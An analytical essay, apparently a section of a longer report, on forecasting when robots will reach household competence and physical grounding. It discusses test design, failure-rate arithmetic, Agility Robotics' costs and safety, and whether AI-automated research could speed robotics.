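The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that does not sell robots, has published the only forecast that ties understanding to rich sensory experience. GESDA's *World-modelling and embodied AI* describes three stages. Within five years, researchers combine vision, sound and language with simple world models in simulation, with little grounding in reality. Within ten, robots learn from continual sensory experience throughout their working lives. Within 25, they handle objects and explore much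 as people do, and grounding in the physical world becomes standard.

Parts of GESDA's forecast are already happening. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks its robot had never performed, which resembles the better generalization that GESDA expects within ten years. Robots' ability to keep learning throughout their working lives is much less advanced. The last stage of the forecast can't be graded because GESDA doesn't say how to recognize grounding. A forecaster could fix this by predicting the year a robot will pass a specific test, such as ranking unfamiliar objects by slipperiness as accurately as a person does.

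## Why the date is hard to predict

In 2025 Huang told journalists that general-purpose robots were "a few-years-away problem", while Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. They were predicting different events, since engineers can solve a technical problem years before anyone makes money from the solution. Scientific American nonetheless quotes both to show how widely experts disagree.

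### Questions precise enough to judge

Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" so that events can prove it right or wrong, then gives it a chance of around 6%. For practical competence, a question of this kind might read:

> Before January 1, 2036, will an organization with no financial stake in robots publish a trial in which a robot on general sale for under $50,000 completes at least 90% of 600 household chores? The organization picks 30 occupied homes that the maker has never seen and sets 20 chores in each from a secret list. An adult who doesn't know the home must first finish each chore in under 30 minutes. The robot gets spoken instructions and three times as much time as the adult took, but no remote help. It fails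 a chore if it breaks something or a person has to step in.

Conceptual grounding needs a different test:

> Before January 1, 2036, will a peer-reviewed paper report that a robot judges slipperiness as well as people do? The robot and 50 adults handle 40 dry objects that are new to all of them, then rank the objects by how slippery they would be in wet hands. Experimenters then wet the objects and measure the friction. The robot's ranking must match both the measurements and the adults' average ranking at least as closely as the median adult's does. The robot must also use written descriptions to pick out nine of ten further objects of kinds it has never encountered.

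The second question could easily be answered "yes" first, because a robot with clumsy hands can still rank objects. A model that had learned only from text and pictures might even pass using a camera. To show whether physical experience made the difference, the test should also require that a copy of the model without the robot training do clearly worse. That requirement would probably make the date later.

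Small changes to the household question also affect the date. Figure's robots already finish three practiced chores a little over half the time in new homes, so a 50% pass mark on a published list of chores could be quite close. A 90% pass mark on chores kept secret beforehand is much harder to reach, and the price limit adds the time needed to make the robot cheap enough.

Bodily meaning has no agreed test, so nobody can write such a question for it, and this affects any forecast that includes it. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that no machine will ever have bodily meaning can't give a median date, however fast robots improve.

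### Failures that an average hides

Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of one-minute tasks. An eight-hour shift contains 480 of them, so it fails about five times. If q is the chance of failing a task and failures are independent, the chance of getting through n tasks without one is

(1 − q)ⁿ,

which here is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%.

| Failures per task | Expected failures in a shift | Chance of a shift with none |
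|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.048 | 95% |

Real failures tend to cluster. A robot might work perfectly all day and then fail repeatedly when the evening sun hits its camera. The average also counts a dropped towel the same as a dropped kettle.

Published figures often don't measure how reliably a robot does its task. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports 98 to 100% availability for Digit, which normally means the share of time a machine is ready to work. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) gives a task accuracy of about 98% at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where Digit moved 100,000 bins in about 17 months. If that accuracy applies to each bin, Digit moved about 196 bins a day and made about four errors. Warehouse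 staff can deal with four errors a day, but someone who bought a robot to look after a frail parent might not accept that many.

Each tenfold cut in a robot's error rate may take as long as the last because the remaining failures are rarer. To collect ten examples of a failure that happens once in 100 tasks, engineers need about 1,000 tasks. For one that happens once in 10,000, they need about 100,000. If a company's fleet does ten times as much work every three years, its engineers can collect enough examples for one tenfold cut every three years. A forecaster who treats a 99% success rate as nearly finished would therefore overlook the six years needed to get from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 10,000.

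### Two curves through three points

Robot trends also cover too few years to show their shape. In an invented example, testers measure the longest chore a robot can finish in half its attempts in an unfamiliar home, and get 1 minute in 2024, 2 minutes in 2025 and 4 minutes in 2026. If t is the number of years since 2024, the exponential curve 2ᵗ and the quadratic curve 1 + t/2 + t²/2 both fit all three results exactly.

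| Curve | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | About 2033 |
| Adds one minute more each year than the year before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | About 2054 |

Both curves are reasonable, but they give dates 21 years apart. Another year of testing would hardly help, because few household trials could measure the difference between 7 minutes and 8.

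Real robot data are worse than this because companies choose their own tasks and grade their own results. If a company always exaggerated by the same factor, the trend would still rise at the right rate. But if it moved to easier demonstrations as competition increased, progress would look faster than it was.

Forecasts of AI coding draw on more data and still change a lot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases some of its work on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that disagreement about whether this length is growing faster than exponentially can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also don't know what task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any length would. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median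 date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

The group's view of overall progress changed even more. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in the group's 2025 scenario. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, but a reader who followed the group would have gone from expecting delays to expecting an early arrival.

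### Factories, batteries and safety rules

Agility, the maker of Digit, began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as the first US-listed company built entirely around humanoids. Agility's disclosures before the listing show how slowly the physical side of the business can progress.

In 2025 Agility had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). It plans to lease its new model, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month. According to 钛媒体, materials for the previous model cost about $125,000 per robot, and materials for Digit 5 will initially cost about $150,000 because it has more sensors and safety computers. Agility expects this to fall to $75,000 if it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 if it makes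 10,000, so it has to sell many expensive robots before it can make them cheaply.

Crowe reports that the company projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035, far fewer than the billion humanoids in some forecasts. Better software would increase demand and could speed this up, but forecasts of robots in ordinary use should allow several years between a capable policy and a large fleet.

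It is hard to judge even whether robots are "profitable," the term used in Brooks's forecast. Agility expects a leased robot to bring in about $500,000 over five years and cost about $240,000, excluding research and administration. According to 钛媒体, GXO's chief executive said in August that its 45 humanoid pilots had not yet paid for themselves and probably wouldn't for some years. GXO has since agreed to use Digit at two more sites, so a customer may adopt robots well before they save it money.

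Safety may cause a longer delay than cost. In OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, calls it the biggest bottleneck, because humanoids have had to work in areas closed to people. A wheeled robot can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone, and Agility's Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, says Digit 5 is designed to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it doesn't understand. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that experts are still writing the international safety standard for robots that balance. A home robot would need to be safe around children and pets, not just trained staff.

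Agility's schedule for its Digit 5 robot has slipped. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) puts early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability near the end of that year. A delay of a few months matters little to a forecast measured in decades, but such delays would add up if a good home robot is several hardware generations away.

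Batteries have turned out to be less of an obstacle, at least in warehouses. Agility's Digit 5 robot runs for only 90 minutes, compared with about four hours for its predecessor, but it recharges in nine minutes. It could therefore work for nearly 22 hours a day, while the older model could manage about 16. Forecasters who count every hardware limit as a fixed delay can miss solutions like faster charging.

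Money and politics can also change the date. Agility had expected to raise more than $620 million from its listing but raised about $465 million after many shareholders withdrew. Black reports that Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that US regulators have added Chinese robots to an import ban list. Cheap humanoids could therefore reach Chinese homes years before American ones.

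### If AI does the research

All these estimates could be too late if AI speeds up robotics. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

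The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, from which the forecasters calculate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Depending on the method, they now forecast the automated researcher for anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.

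These forecasts are about research done on computers, but they may also apply to robotics, because much of that work is now done on computers too. Automated researchers could write better simulators, find ways to combine data from different touch sensors, and design robot hands that are easier to build. Most importantly, they might find a learning method closer to a child's, which would make much of the data collection unnecessary.

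The reply is that robots also need physical trials, factories and new recordings, which faster thinking doesn't speed up as much. If R is the years of research on computers, P is the years of physical work, and s and h are how many times faster each becomes, the total time is

T = R/s + P/h.

Suppose a good home robot would take six years of research and six years of physical work. If research became ten times as fast and physical work didn't change, the total would fall from 12 years to 6.6. Making research a thousand times as fast would save only another seven months. But if research were ten times as fast and physical work twice as fast, the total would be 3.6 years, so the estimate depends heavily on how much physical work speeds up.

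Some physical work can speed up. A thousand robots can do in a day what one robot does in nearly three years, and better simulation can replace some trials. Durability testing is harder to speed up, because the surest way to learn whether a robot's fingertip can withstand a year of dishwashing is to use it for that long.

Production is a further limit. Black says Agility's factory is designed to make 10,000 robots a year, which he calls a stretch goal because the whole US has installed only about 37,000 industrial robots a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total would pass 13 million, enough for a tenth of American homes, in the eleventh year. If production doubled every six months, the total would pass 13 million in the sixth year. Robots that help build robots might make the faster rate possible, but they would first have to be good at factory work.

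Past forecasts don't settle which side is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. But forecasts of robot products have mostly predicted them too early. People who think robotics is becoming a branch of AI research, rather than still being mainly about machines, will give more weight to the record of AI forecasts.

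### Years, decades or never

The date for practical competence depends most on how quickly failures become rarer. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a robot fails at 10% of household tasks that take one minute, which is roughly the failure rate per towel that Figure's results imply. The table shows when it would reach two standards.

| Time for each tenfold cut in failures | About five failures per 480 tasks | 90% chance of no failures in 480 tasks |
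|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2027 | 2029 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | Late 2034 |
| 10 years | End of 2036 | 2053 |

Automated researchers would make the first row more likely if physical trials can keep up with them. The last row is more plausible if force and touch require new sensors and years of new recordings. Approval and production then add further delay. "Never" would be the right answer if the failure rate levelled off above what owners would tolerate, or if specialized machines did the chores so cheaply that nobody paid to finish developing a general-purpose robot.

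The date for conceptual grounding depends mostly on whether a system has to match people's judgments about a few properties or use physical concepts as flexibly as people do. The first could take years and the second decades, even with the same robots. Someone who accepts that a self-maintaining robot has a stake in its own survival could give an early date for bodily meaning, while someone who requires a living body would say that no robot made of replaceable parts could ever have it.
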